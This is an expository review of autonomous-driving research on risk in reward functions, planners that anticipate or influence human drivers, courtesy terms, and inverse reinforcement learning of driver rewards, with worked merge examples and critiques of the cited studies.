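When risk is a term in the reward, the agent can trade it for speed. The highway reward of Makantasis and colleagues subtracts 2 points per decision for driving 2 m/s below the desired speed, and 0.37 points for being 1 m beyond the minimum safe distance. The agent makes one decision per second, so closing up that far for a second increases its total reward if it saves a fifth of a second of slow driving. With a larger weight on risk, the agent would have to save more time to justify the same risk, but it could still make the trade.

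A limit on risk does not let an agent accept more risk in exchange for other rewards. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, describe a safety checker based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) that replaces an agent's unsafe actions during both training and testing. Abouelazm and colleagues had found no leading reinforcement-learning method that used RSS. Makantasis and colleagues also add RSS-inspired safety rules outside their reward, but they assume that vehicles on a highway do not stop suddenly, which is the event the RSS following distance is meant to cover.

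Yang and colleagues point out that a strict limit can keep the agent from exploring and leave it with an overcautious policy, so they propose a limit that adapts to the estimated risk. To estimate the risk, they train an agent to drive and look at how far ahead it plans, on the theory that people plan over shorter times when traffic is close. The estimate deliberately depends on the agent's skill as well as on the traffic, because the same scene is more dangerous for a novice.

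A limit also gives the agent no reason to reduce risks that are already below it, and small risks add up. If the limit allows a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury per overtaking manoeuvre, a thousand manoeuvres can together carry a chance of about one in a thousand. Constrained reinforcement learning can limit that total, but only as an average over many drives. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore use risk both as a limit, which rules out the most dangerous paths, and in the cost function, which favours the safer of those that remain.

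## Anticipating the actions of human drivers

The risk a car takes depends on what other drivers do next, and that depends partly on the car. Suppose an autonomous car on a slip road wants to join a busy lane just ahead of a human driver. If the car merges and the human brakes, the car gains 2 points for the time it saves and the human loses 1. If the car merges and the human fails to brake, they crash and the car loses 100. If the car waits, both get 0. When p is the probability that the human fails to brake, merging beats waiting as long as

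2(1 − p) − 100p > 0.

The car should therefore merge only if p is below 2/102, or about 2%. The decision depends on how the car estimates p and on whether its reward function counts the human's lost point.

### People as moving obstacles

Many planners first predict where the other drivers will go and then find a path that avoids them. The prediction may assume constant speed or come from a learned model, but it doesn't depend on what the autonomous car does. In the merge, such a planner predicts that the human will keep going and that merging would cause a crash, so the car waits.

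The planner then predicts that the next driver won't make room either. If everyone in the lane keeps a two-second gap, and the car needs two seconds in front of it and two behind, it has to wait until the traffic thins out. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes cars that never get to merge on a highway or that get stuck at four-way stops for this reason. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) points out that a car turning left across congested traffic may never find the junction clear. Human drivers get through in these situations because other drivers slow down for them.

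Too much caution may also cause crashes. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in California, which found that human drivers rear-ended the autonomous vehicle in 57% of crashes, often because it did something they did not expect. That percentage alone doesn't show that caution caused the crashes, because human drivers also get rear-ended in heavy traffic.

The opposite simplification treats the human as a partner with the same objective as the car. The merge gains 2 points and loses 1, so a planner that maximises the total would merge on the assumption that the human will agree. Dragan considers this model useful for a robot that works with someone on a shared task, but drivers have their own destinations and sometimes compete for the same piece of road.

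### The human's best response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, give the human a reward function of their own and assume that the human maximises it. They infer this function from recorded driving by inverse reinforcement learning. Let x₀ be the current state, u_R the car's planned actions and u_H the human's. The human's best response to the car's plan is

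u_H*(x₀, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H),

where R_H is the human's total reward over the next few moments. The car then chooses the plan that gives the best result for itself, including that response:

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R)).

In the merge, the car compares two plans. If it merges, the human can brake and lose 1 point or keep going and crash, so the human brakes and the car gets 2 points. If it waits, the human drives on and the car gets 0. The car merges because that plan scores higher.

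A more complete model would let each driver reason about the other's reasoning. Dragan argues against it because computing the solution takes too long, there are usually several solutions when the two rewards differ, and people do not seem to make everyday decisions that way. In the simpler model, the human takes the car's plan as given and does not try to influence it.

The human must still know what the car is about to do. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) assumes that people extrapolate from the car's recent movements, and that over a short enough time this extrapolation matches the car's actual plan. This assumption is reasonable when the car is already drifting towards the lane with its indicator on, but much weaker when its plan has only just changed to a swerve.

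### How the car finds its plan

The two maximisations are nested, because the car has to work out the human's best response for every plan it considers. Trying out plans one by one would be too slow, so Sadigh uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the plan raises the car's reward fastest:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R).

The last factor describes how the human's response shifts when the car changes its plan. At the best response, a small change in the human's actions no longer improves R_H, so ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0. Differentiating this condition with respect to u_R gives

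∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R.

A version of the merge with more than two choices shows what the formula does. Let c measure how tightly the car merges, as the braking in m/s² that the human would need to restore their usual gap, and let b be how hard the human actually brakes. Suppose the human dislikes both braking and a short gap, and the car gains from merging tightly but also dislikes a short gap:

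R_H = −½b² − ½(c − b)², R_R = 2c − 2(c − b)².

The second derivative of R_H with respect to b is −2 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the formula gives ½. For each 1 m/s² increase in c, the human brakes 0.5 m/s² harder. If the car predicts this response, its best plan is c = 2. The human then brakes at 1 m/s², the car gains 2 points and the human loses 1, as in the original merge. A planner that treated the human as an obstacle would set b to zero and choose c = 0.5, making the merge only a quarter as tight.

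Sadigh's planner follows this gradient with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. It plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes what the human did and plans again. If the human does not brake at first, the car can still change its plan, provided it has left itself room to do so.

A short planning horizon can keep a car from merging ahead of a human driver. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) compares a short-horizon planner with versions that add a long-term strategic layer. In a simulated merge that started behind the human, the short-horizon car overtook but never changed lane, while the versions with the strategic layer merged in front. A manoeuvre counted as successful only if the car ended up ahead of the human, so waiting for a better moment counted as failure.

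### Making drivers slow down, change lane or go first

A car that can predict human drivers' responses can also try to cause them. Sadigh tested this with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional simulator. In the control condition, the autonomous car's reward function covered only avoiding collisions and maintaining speed. In the experimental conditions, it also included a term for a particular action by the human driver.

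| Effect the reward asked for | What the car did | Result of the statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Human slows down | Merged in front of the human | F(1, 160) = 228.5, p < 0.0001 |
| Human moves left or right | Blocked two lanes, leaving a third open | F(2, 227) = 55.6, p < 0.0001 |
| Human crosses a junction first | Backed up slightly | χ²(1, 129) = 106.4, p < 0.0001 |

Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the added reward had no effect, and these values are low enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The planner chose to back the car up, without anyone programming this as a signal, because reversing made it safer for the human to go and so made going the human's predicted best response.

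The study shows that such a car can influence people, but gives weaker evidence about how safely the car can do so. It tested only ten drivers, in a simulator where a crash could not injure them. The drivers slowed down as intended, but their speeds differed from those the model predicted for an ideal driver. Sadigh also notes that the method considers a single human driver, and that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to several people who react to one another.

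The car does not need a special reward to behave this way. Sadigh and colleagues also show that a car with an ordinary incentive to make progress merges behind the human if it treats them as a moving obstacle, but ahead if it expects them to brake. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that planning with the response model is more efficient, and Dragan reports that it earned the car significantly more reward in a simulator study. However, the car can gain reward by making the drive worse for the human, as it does when it merges ahead and they have to brake.

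*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) aims to help traffic as a whole by getting human drivers into lane arrangements that let more cars through. The paper acknowledges that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly "manipulate" the driver next to it. Each autonomous car considers its influence on only one human, so it could help that driver into a better lane while slowing down three others.

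### Who has to give way

The nested model lets the car move first and leaves the human to adapt. Suppose that a crash costs the human 100 points as well, and that braking costs the human 1 point whether or not the car merges. The possible results for the car and the human are then:

| | Human brakes | Human keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | 2, −1 | −100, −100 |
| Car waits | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

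Two of these outcomes are stable, because neither driver could do better by changing only their own choice. Either the car merges and the human brakes, or the car waits and the human keeps going. A car that assumes it moves first always picks the outcome that suits it, so the two crash if the human makes the same assumption.

Sadigh accepts that the model would work badly against an adversary but considers it good enough for everyday driving. Schwarting and colleagues think that having a leader and a follower makes sense at a four-way stop, where the first to arrive goes first, but that in many situations nobody can tell who should lead. They therefore let each driver repeatedly adjust to the other until neither would gain by changing, which is a Nash equilibrium. This removes the car's built-in advantage. But both stable outcomes in the table are Nash equilibria, so which one the method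 reaches still depends on something else, such as where the search begins or what the car believes about the other driver.

Always giving way doesn't solve the problem either. If a selfish human driver believes that autonomous cars back off more than 99% of the time, keeping going has an expected loss of less than 1 point, so it is better than braking. If a fleet of autonomous cars almost always gave way, people could learn not to let them in, and the rare car that failed to back off would be in more danger.

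### Counting the other driver's inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, argue that better predictions put more of a burden on the reward function. A planner that treats people as obstacles stays out of their way even if its reward is selfish. A planner that knows they will brake starts cutting them off. Their solution adds a courtesy term to the car's cost:

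C = C_self + λ · max{0, C_H − C_alt}.

C_H is the human's cost under the car's plan, C_alt is the human's cost in some alternative situation, and λ sets how much the difference between them matters. In the merge, the human's alternative is to drive on undisturbed, so the inconvenience is 1 point. Ignoring the risk of a crash, merging is worth 2 − λ to the car, so the car waits if λ is above 2.

Courtesy also makes the car more careful. If λ is 1 and a crash also lowers the human's reward by 100 points, merging is worthwhile only if (1 − p) − 200p is positive. The car then merges only if the probability of failure is below about 0.5%, instead of 2%.

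In the version with adjustable tightness, courtesy changes how tightly the car merges before it affects whether the car merges at all. The best value of c becomes 4/(2 + λ). With λ = 2, the car merges half as tightly as before, which reduces its own gain by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5 points, and the human's loss by three quarters, from 1 to 0.25.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations at one-tenth scale. When the human drove at 0.85 m/s, a selfish car merged into a small gap and made the human brake. Raising λ widened the gap until the human could hold a steady speed. At 0.9 m/s, the courteous car dropped back and merged behind the human. When turning left, the courteous car waited in the middle of the junction, whereas the selfish car turned at once.

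What counts as an inconvenience depends on the alternative situation used for comparison. Sun and colleagues compared three alternatives in a scene where a human driver wants to turn right into the path of an autonomous car.

| Alternative for the human | What a courteous car does |
|---|---|
| The car isn't there | Slows down and lets the human turn |
| The car does all it can to help | Slows down and lets the human turn |
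| The car carries on as before | Goes first |

Under the last alternative, the human would have had to wait anyway, so a car that drives on causes no extra inconvenience. This resembles right of way, where a driver already on the main road has less obligation to someone who wants to join it.

Sun and colleagues decided against adding the human's cost to the car's because this would penalise the car for costs it didn't cause. That argument works only for some alternatives. If the alternative is a car that helps the human as much as it can, C_H can never fall below C_alt, so the maximum in the formula has no effect. C_alt is then a constant at each planning step, and subtracting a constant does not change which plan is best. The car therefore behaves as if its designers had added the human's cost directly.

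A high λ can also make the car rude to everyone else. Sun and colleagues simulated a car blocked by an obstacle, with a human approaching and a third vehicle behind. Because the car was courteous only towards the human, it backed up to block the third vehicle until the human had passed. Sun and colleagues concede that this may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to many people at once remains an open problem.

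They then tested whether people drive as if they cared about courtesy. They took 153 lane changes to the left from recordings of Interstate 80 in California, inferred cost functions from 100 of them, and tested these on the other 53. The cost function with a courtesy term produced paths closer to the human ones and left larger gaps for the driver behind. An extra term nearly always improves the fit to training data, so the results on the 53 unseen lane changes are the more important evidence.

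The inferred weights are harder to interpret. Adding a courtesy term lowered the weight on speed from about 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on smooth acceleration from 580 to 67,000, relative to a weight of 1 for reaching the target lane. Because one new term changes the other weights this much, the weights probably do not measure separate motives. Some of the apparent courtesy could be a preference for smooth driving, or the reverse.

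*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) defines courtesy as changing the other driver's behaviour as little as possible. Its courtesy reward is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the other driver would probably do without the car and what they will probably do with it. Suppose the human would have a 5% chance of braking without the car. A tight merge that raises this to 95% gives a reward of 0.07, while a roomy merge that raises it to 20% gives 0.91. Unlike Sun and colleagues' term, this reward also falls when the change is welcome, such as when the car moves aside and the human gladly speeds up.

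### Selfish, prosocial and competitive drivers

Schwarting and colleagues borrow a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how someone weighs their own reward against another person's. It is an angle φ in the formula

g = cos(φ) · r_self + sin(φ) · r_other.

For an autonomous car with angle φ, the merge has a value of 2 cos φ − sin φ. This is negative when tan φ is above 2, so the car waits if its angle is above about 63°.

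| Orientation | Angle φ | Value of the merge to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 2.1 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 2.0 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.7 |
| Altruistic | 90° | −1.0 |

Dividing the formula by cos φ gives r_self + tan(φ) · r_other, so in this merge an angle of 63° and a courtesy weight of 2 give the same threshold. In other situations the two can differ, because under the angle formula a prosocial car gains from helping someone even if it caused them no inconvenience, and a competitive car gains from making the human brake.

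The angle also helps to predict what the human will do. If the car stays on the slip road and indicates, a human who brakes to let it in loses 1 point and gives the car 2. The human will therefore yield if 2 sin φ is greater than cos φ, which is true for angles above about 27°. This means that prosocial drivers will yield but egoistic ones won't. Schwarting and colleagues cite psychological studies in which about half of people are prosocial and about 40% individualistic. If drivers are similar, the car should not have to let many of them pass before one yields, and it never has to force anyone to brake.

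To estimate a driver's angle, the car predicts a path for each candidate value and checks which prediction best matches what the driver does. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101, using reward functions they had inferred from the same dataset. They compared the squared error in predicted positions with the error from a model in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

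| Model of the other drivers | Squared error relative to the obstacle model |
|---|---|
| Everyone responds, and everyone is egoistic | 0.947 |
| Best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Angle estimated continuously | 0.753 |

Modelling people as responsive but selfish reduced the error by only about 5%. Most of the 25% improvement came from letting the angle vary between drivers and over time. The merging drivers were significantly more competitive than the others (p < 0.002).

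The angle may not describe a driver's personality, though. In one of the merges, a driver in the target lane appeared egoistic, then prosocial while dropping back to make a gap, then egoistic again once the other car was in, all within seconds. People can change their minds about letting someone in, but an angle that can change at any moment can also reflect other influences, such as a brake light farther ahead, so it may improve predictions without explaining why the driver braked.

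Schwarting and colleagues suggest that designers could give an autonomous car a prosocial angle or let it become more competitive when merging, as people do. They demonstrated this kind of planning only in simulation. In their left-turn example, the car lets two egoistic drivers pass, then turns when an altruistic one slows down.

### Drivers who do not respond as predicted

So far the human has always chosen the best response. A common way to relax this is the noisily rational model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

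P(u_H) ∝ exp(β · R_H(u_H)).

The parameter β sets how reliably the driver picks the better action. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the driver comes closer to always picking the best one. Sadigh uses this model to infer reward functions and interpret drivers' actions, with the size of the rewards in place of β.

In the merge, the human driver loses 1 point for braking and 100 for crashing, so the driver fails to brake with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(99β)).

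| β | Probability that the human fails to brake | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻⁴³ | Merge |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | Merge |
| 0.03 | 4.9% | Wait |
| 0.01 | 27% | Wait |

The threshold of 2% corresponds to a β of about 0.04. A β of 1 doesn't look extreme in ordinary driving, where a driver with two options that differ by 1 point would pick the worse one 27% of the time. With the same β, however, a mistake that leads to a crash is practically impossible. In the formula, people make fewer errors when more is at stake, but a driver looking at a phone doesn't know what is at stake. A model that fits everyday driving well can therefore greatly underestimate the probability of a mistake at the merge.

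Data can't easily correct this overconfidence. To show with 95% confidence that drivers fail to brake in fewer than 2% of merges, researchers would need to observe about 150 merges in which every driver braked, and those drivers would have to resemble the ones the car will meet.

Confidence-aware prediction, an approach that Fisac, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues developed, treats β as something to estimate while driving. The car keeps a probability for each candidate value and updates it whenever it sees the human act:

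b′(β) ∝ b(β) · P(u_H | β).

Suppose the car assigns a 98% probability to β = 0.05 and 2% to β = 0.01. The chance that the human fails to brake is then 1.2%, and the car would merge. But as it moves towards the lane, the human speeds up, although easing off scores 40 points higher in the model. With these two options, speeding up is over three times as likely under β = 0.01, which describes a less reliable driver, so the probability of that value rises to 6.4%. The chance of a failure to brake rises to 2.4%, and the car waits, without having to identify why the model was wrong.

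This protects the car from errors in its own model but makes it wait more. Low confidence spreads the predictions over more possible movements, which in dense traffic can again leave the car unable to merge. A low β also means modelling unexplained behaviour as random. A driver determined to reach the next exit may be predictable once that goal is known, and a model that includes the goal would then help more than lower confidence.

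People also deviate from the model in systematic ways. Sun and colleagues draw on prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. If the lost point feels like 2 points to the human, a car that gives the human's feelings full weight gains nothing from the merge. Attitudes to risk also matter. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 2% chance that the car will not back off. If a crash counts as a loss of 100 points, the expected loss from continuing is 2 points, and the driver should brake. If the driver treats a crash as a loss of only 30 points, the expected loss is 0.6 and they keep going.

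Designers can instead keep the model and make the planner robust to errors in the model. *SHARP* describes planning for a car whose safety shield can override its normal actions. In one test of the 2021 system, the simulated human followed a standard traffic model with a one-second reaction time and changed lanes at random. The planner's own model did not include this behaviour. Over 50 trials, the planners still outperformed the baseline. Fifty trials are enough to compare average performance but too few to reliably detect a 2% failure rate.

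### Testing a driver before merging

A person who isn't sure whether another driver will let them in often edges towards the lane and watches. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, wanted cars to do the same. To calculate the value of edging over in the merge, suppose 5% of drivers are distracted and would not brake, while the rest always would. This 5% risk is above 2%, so the car should wait.

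Now suppose the car first nudges towards the lane, and that 90% of attentive drivers and 10% of distracted ones slow down. If the human slows down, the chance that they are distracted falls from 5% to 0.6%, and the car can merge. If they don't, the chance rises to 32%, and the car stays where it is. The human slows down in 86% of cases, and merging is then worth about 1.4 points, so the nudge is worth 1.2 points before subtracting any penalty for the nudge itself.

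A planner that could foresee what it will learn would discover this by itself, but the calculation is too slow for continuous traffic. Sadigh therefore adds a bonus to the reward:

r = r_R + λ[H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1})].

H is the entropy of the car's belief b about the driver, which measures how uncertain the car is, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Because the car is rewarded for becoming more certain, it learned to nudge into a lane, brake lightly in front of someone and inch forward at a junction.

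Eight drivers aged 21 to 26 tried this in the simulator, either paying attention to the road or playing a game on a phone. The car identified their state more accurately when it probed them than when it only watched. Averaged over probing and watching, the probability it assigned to a driver being attentive was 66% for attentive drivers and 34% for distracted ones. Those averages include the uncertain early moments of each drive, but 66% is well below the 98% that the merge requires.

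Probing can be dangerous. Sadigh reports that the car, with its basic reward for safety and progress, sometimes came dangerously close to the human's car, collided with it or left the road. A bonus for information gives the car a reason to provoke a reaction, so the penalties for risk have to be strong enough to keep the provocation mild.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a car that probes for the preferred speed of the driver behind it and then influences that driver's behavior. Without probing, the car may underestimate the preferred speed, because the driver is stuck behind it and can't go faster. If the preferred speed is above a cutoff, such as 23 m/s, the car moves alongside the widest gap in the next lane and slows down until the driver changes lanes. The driver ends up in a faster lane, but is blocked first.

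### Interaction in newer training methods

The driving agents of 2025 and 2026 described earlier learn from experience how other vehicles react, and seldom compute another driver's best response. In self-play, for instance, the policy learns by trial and error which merges make its copies brake. This removes the nested optimisation and the limit to one other driver, but the policy learns the responses of its copies rather than those of people.

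Sisask and colleagues represent differences between drivers more simply, with random collision coefficients. Some drivers in the traffic lose more from a crash than others, and no one has to label them as attentive or prosocial.

Training on recordings, by contrast, can again teach the agent to treat other drivers as moving obstacles. Replayed drivers never brake for the agent, so an agent that merges gets hit and learns to wait. Cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model create the opposite bias. They reliably brake for a vehicle ahead but never make room for one trying to merge, so an agent can learn to cut in but not to wait for a driver to let it in.

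Selim and colleagues add a penalty for plans that fit badly with the recorded traffic. This penalty resembles the 2020 definition of courtesy because it favours plans that let other drivers do what they would have done anyway.

Explicit terms for courtesy are less common in these reward functions. CaRL's, for example, has no term for making another driver brake. If the human in the merge brakes in time, CaRL keeps its full reward, and the point the human loses isn't counted.

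## Learning the reward from demonstrations, comparisons and ratings

A reward function inferred from recorded driving can help a planner anticipate other drivers. It can also serve as the autonomous car's own reward, so designers don't have to choose the weights by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) write that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. A highway driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. People teach young adults to drive by demonstrating, because that is easier than listing a weight for each of these factors.

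### Matching a demonstrator's averages

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually starts from features, which are numbers that describe a state, such as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s). Designers choose the features φ, and the weights w are unknown. The expected return of a policy π is then

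w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)].

The numbers in μ(π) are the policy's feature expectations, or how much of each feature it accumulates on an average drive. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return, whatever the weights. A learner can therefore do as well as the demonstrator without knowing the demonstrator's weights. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations from recorded drives, and start with any policy.
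2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning on those weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is very small.

The algorithm produces a mix of policies, and the car picks one at random at the start of each drive. In their highway simulator, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated several driving styles for about two minutes each, including one in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm imitated that style too, because its only standard of good driving is the demonstration.

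Matching averages can also miss what makes a driver safe. A driver who always keeps a two-second gap has the same average gap as a mix of policies that keeps one second on half its drives and three seconds on the rest. If the average gap is the only feature, the algorithm accepts the mix even though it tailgates half the time. A feature that counts gaps below 1.5 seconds would rule it out, so designers still influence the result by choosing the features.

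### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same averages but choose among the many ways of matching them. They take the probability distribution over drives with the greatest entropy, which favours no drive more than the averages require. If f(ζ) is the sum of the features over a drive ζ, this distribution is

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

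where θ contains the weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisily rational model applied to whole drives. Each additional point of reward makes a drive about 2.7 times as probable.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded drives most probable. The gradient for each recorded drive, on average, is

observed features − expected features = f̃ − Σ P(ζ)f(ζ).

The weight on speed rises if people drive faster than the model predicts, and the weight on closeness falls if they leave more room than it predicts.

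Suppose a driver comes up behind a slow lorry ten times and has three options each time. Each option has a speed and a closeness to the lorry, both scaled from 0 to 1.

| Drive | Speed | Closeness | Times recorded | Probability at first | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 | 33% | 37% |
| Overtake and leave room | 0.9 | 0.3 | 7 | 33% | 38% |
| Overtake and cut in | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 | 33% | 25% |

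The recorded averages are 0.81 for speed and 0.31 for closeness. With both weights at zero, the model's averages are 0.77 and 0.40, so the gradient is +0.04 for speed and −0.09 for closeness. A step size of 10 changes the weights to 0.43 and −0.9, which makes cutting in less probable. The model's average for speed is now too low, and the next gradient is +0.07 for speed and −0.04 for closeness. Training settles at weights of about 4.4 and −4.8, where the model's probabilities equal the recorded 20%, 70% and 10%.

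Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on route choice, using over 100,000 miles of GPS data they collected from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 numbers, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most probable route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a prediction based on travel time alone. Taxi drivers often take different roads, so their trips provide plenty of evidence about which roads they prefer, but much less about collisions.

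### Collision weights without collisions

If no recorded drive contains a collision, the observed collision feature is zero. The model still gives some probability to candidate drives that crash, so the gradient on the collision weight is

0 − P(collision),

which is always negative. Each update lowers the weight, and it never reaches a final value.

The collision weight falls more slowly as training continues, because the crash becomes less probable. Suppose each scene offers three safe drives and one that crashes, and the four are otherwise equally good. With a step size of 1, the weight is about −3.5 after 100 updates, −5.8 after 1,000 and −8.1 after 10,000. The recordings are the same in all three cases, so the weight depends mainly on when training stopped.

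A regulariser, which penalises large weights, stops the collision weight from falling indefinitely. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) subtracted λθ² from the training objective and tried three values of λ. With 35 crash-free recordings, the number they used for each driver, the collision weight in this example would settle at the following values.

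| λ | One candidate in four crashes | Half the candidates crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.0 | −3.8 |
| 0.01 | −4.8 | −5.7 |
| 0.001 | −6.8 | −7.7 |

The drivers' behaviour is identical in all six cases. The differences come from the regulariser and the program that generates candidate drives. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the collision weight at −10, and found that this predicted drivers' behaviour more accurately than learning the weight.

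More data would not necessarily help. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses 80 ramp merges on Interstate 80 for training. Even if one merge in 1,000 ended in a collision, there would be a 92% chance that a set of 80 contained none. A single collision in a million drives would stop the fall at about −12.7 in the first example, where one candidate in four crashes. But that value would reflect how rarely people crash, which is a poor measure of how much they want to avoid crashing, because the model treats every crash as a choice, even one caused by a moment's inattention.

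A weight that makes crashes improbable in this model can still be far too small as a collision penalty in reinforcement learning. With a weight of −10, the model makes a crash about 22,000 times less probable than an otherwise identical safe drive. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy to maximize the sum of its rewards. Huang and colleagues scale speed so that a five-second drive scores at most 1. If the weight on speed were also 1, fifty seconds at top speed would offset the penalty for a collision. They use their reward function only to choose among candidate drives and caution that its use in ordinary reinforcement learning needs further study.

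### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Demonstrations do not determine a unique reward, and collision weights are an extreme case of this problem. Ziebart and colleagues point out that any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. Doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged. The maximum-entropy model rules out the all-zero reward unless people choose at random, and it fixes the scale by how consistently they choose. But a feature's weight cancels out if the feature has the same value for every candidate drive in a scene. For example, recordings in which nobody could have left the road contain no evidence about how bad leaving it would be.

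Features that usually change together cause a similar ambiguity. Suppose drivers keep a two-second gap because they need time to react. A reward that penalises collision risk and one that penalises short gaps can both explain this. But an autonomous car that reacts in a tenth of a second could follow more closely under the first reward, while it would keep the human gap under the second.

Abbeel and Ng's result still holds here, because a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations earns the same return under either reward. But it holds only under the conditions of the demonstration. When designers train a car with different brakes, sensors or surrounding traffic, they have to choose between rewards that fit the recordings equally well.

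### Drivers on Highway 101

Huang and colleagues inferred reward functions from driving recorded on a 640 m stretch of US Highway 101 between 7:50 and 8:05 a.m. They assume that a driver considers several possible trajectories for the next five seconds, predicts how others will react to each, and chooses one with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. Each trajectory combines one of 11 target speeds with staying in the lane or moving to the lane on either side. Drivers behind the car are assumed to follow their recorded movements unless the car gets too close to them. They then brake according to the Intelligent Driver Model.

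The reward function has eight features: speed, acceleration along the road, sideways acceleration, jerk, risk in front, risk behind, collisions, and braking by other drivers. Risk in front is e^(−h), where h is the time headway in seconds, so it falls from 0.37 at one second to 0.14 at two. Most drivers gave high weight to risk in front and behind, but they differed in how much weight they gave to speed, comfort and the inconvenience they caused others.

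To measure accuracy, Huang and colleagues took the model's three most probable drives and calculated how far the closest one ended from the driver's actual position after five seconds. They averaged this over 100 vehicles.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One set of weights for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Standard traffic formulas for following and lane changes | 4.50 m |
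| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

This comparison favours the inferred rewards, which had three attempts at each prediction while the other two models had one. The advantage of separate weights is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues cut each vehicle's drive of 50 to 70 seconds into 50 five-second pieces, so the pieces must overlap. They randomly chose 35 for training and 15 for testing, so nearly every test piece shares some seconds with the training data.

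Including the effect on other drivers clearly helped when all drivers shared one set of reward weights. Removing the feature for other drivers' braking raised the error from 2.68 to 3.41 m. When the simulated drivers behind could not react, the model fitted its training data slightly better, but its test error rose to 3.17 m. Without those reactions, lane changes that make another driver brake look like crashes, although real drivers routinely complete them.

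### Drivers who avoid a risk

Close calls could show how much drivers dislike collisions, since a driver who refuses a risky gap gives up progress to avoid a possible crash. The original maximum-entropy model, by Ziebart and colleagues, is poorly suited to learning from this evidence. When outcomes are uncertain, it uses an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the average of e^R over its possible outcomes, where R is the reward.

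In the merge from the previous section, the reward is 2 for a successful merge, −100 for a crash and 0 for waiting. If the other driver fails to brake half the time, the average of e^R is ½e² + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7, for merging and 1 for waiting. The model therefore predicts a merge 79% of the time, although the expected reward of merging is −49. A larger crash penalty would have almost no effect, because e^R is already close to zero for a crash and can't go below it. If real drivers wait, the model can fit their behaviour only by lowering the reward for merging itself, as if they disliked merging rather than the risk of a crash.

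Maximum causal entropy, a later formulation, avoids this by averaging the rewards over chance outcomes before taking the exponential, so a driver's choice to wait gives some information about the collision weight. If the chance of a crash is 1%, a driver who prefers to wait must count a crash as worse than −198 points. But this assumes the driver estimates the risk correctly. A driver who believes the chance is 5% would wait if a crash counted as anything worse than −38 points.

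Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, infer the driver's attitude to risk along with the cost function. They assume that the driver evaluates an uncertain cost Z by

ρ(Z) = max over q in U of E_q[Z],

where U is a set of probability distributions. If U contains only the true distribution, the driver minimises expected cost. If it contains every possible distribution, the driver considers only the worst case. Conditional value at risk lies between these extremes.

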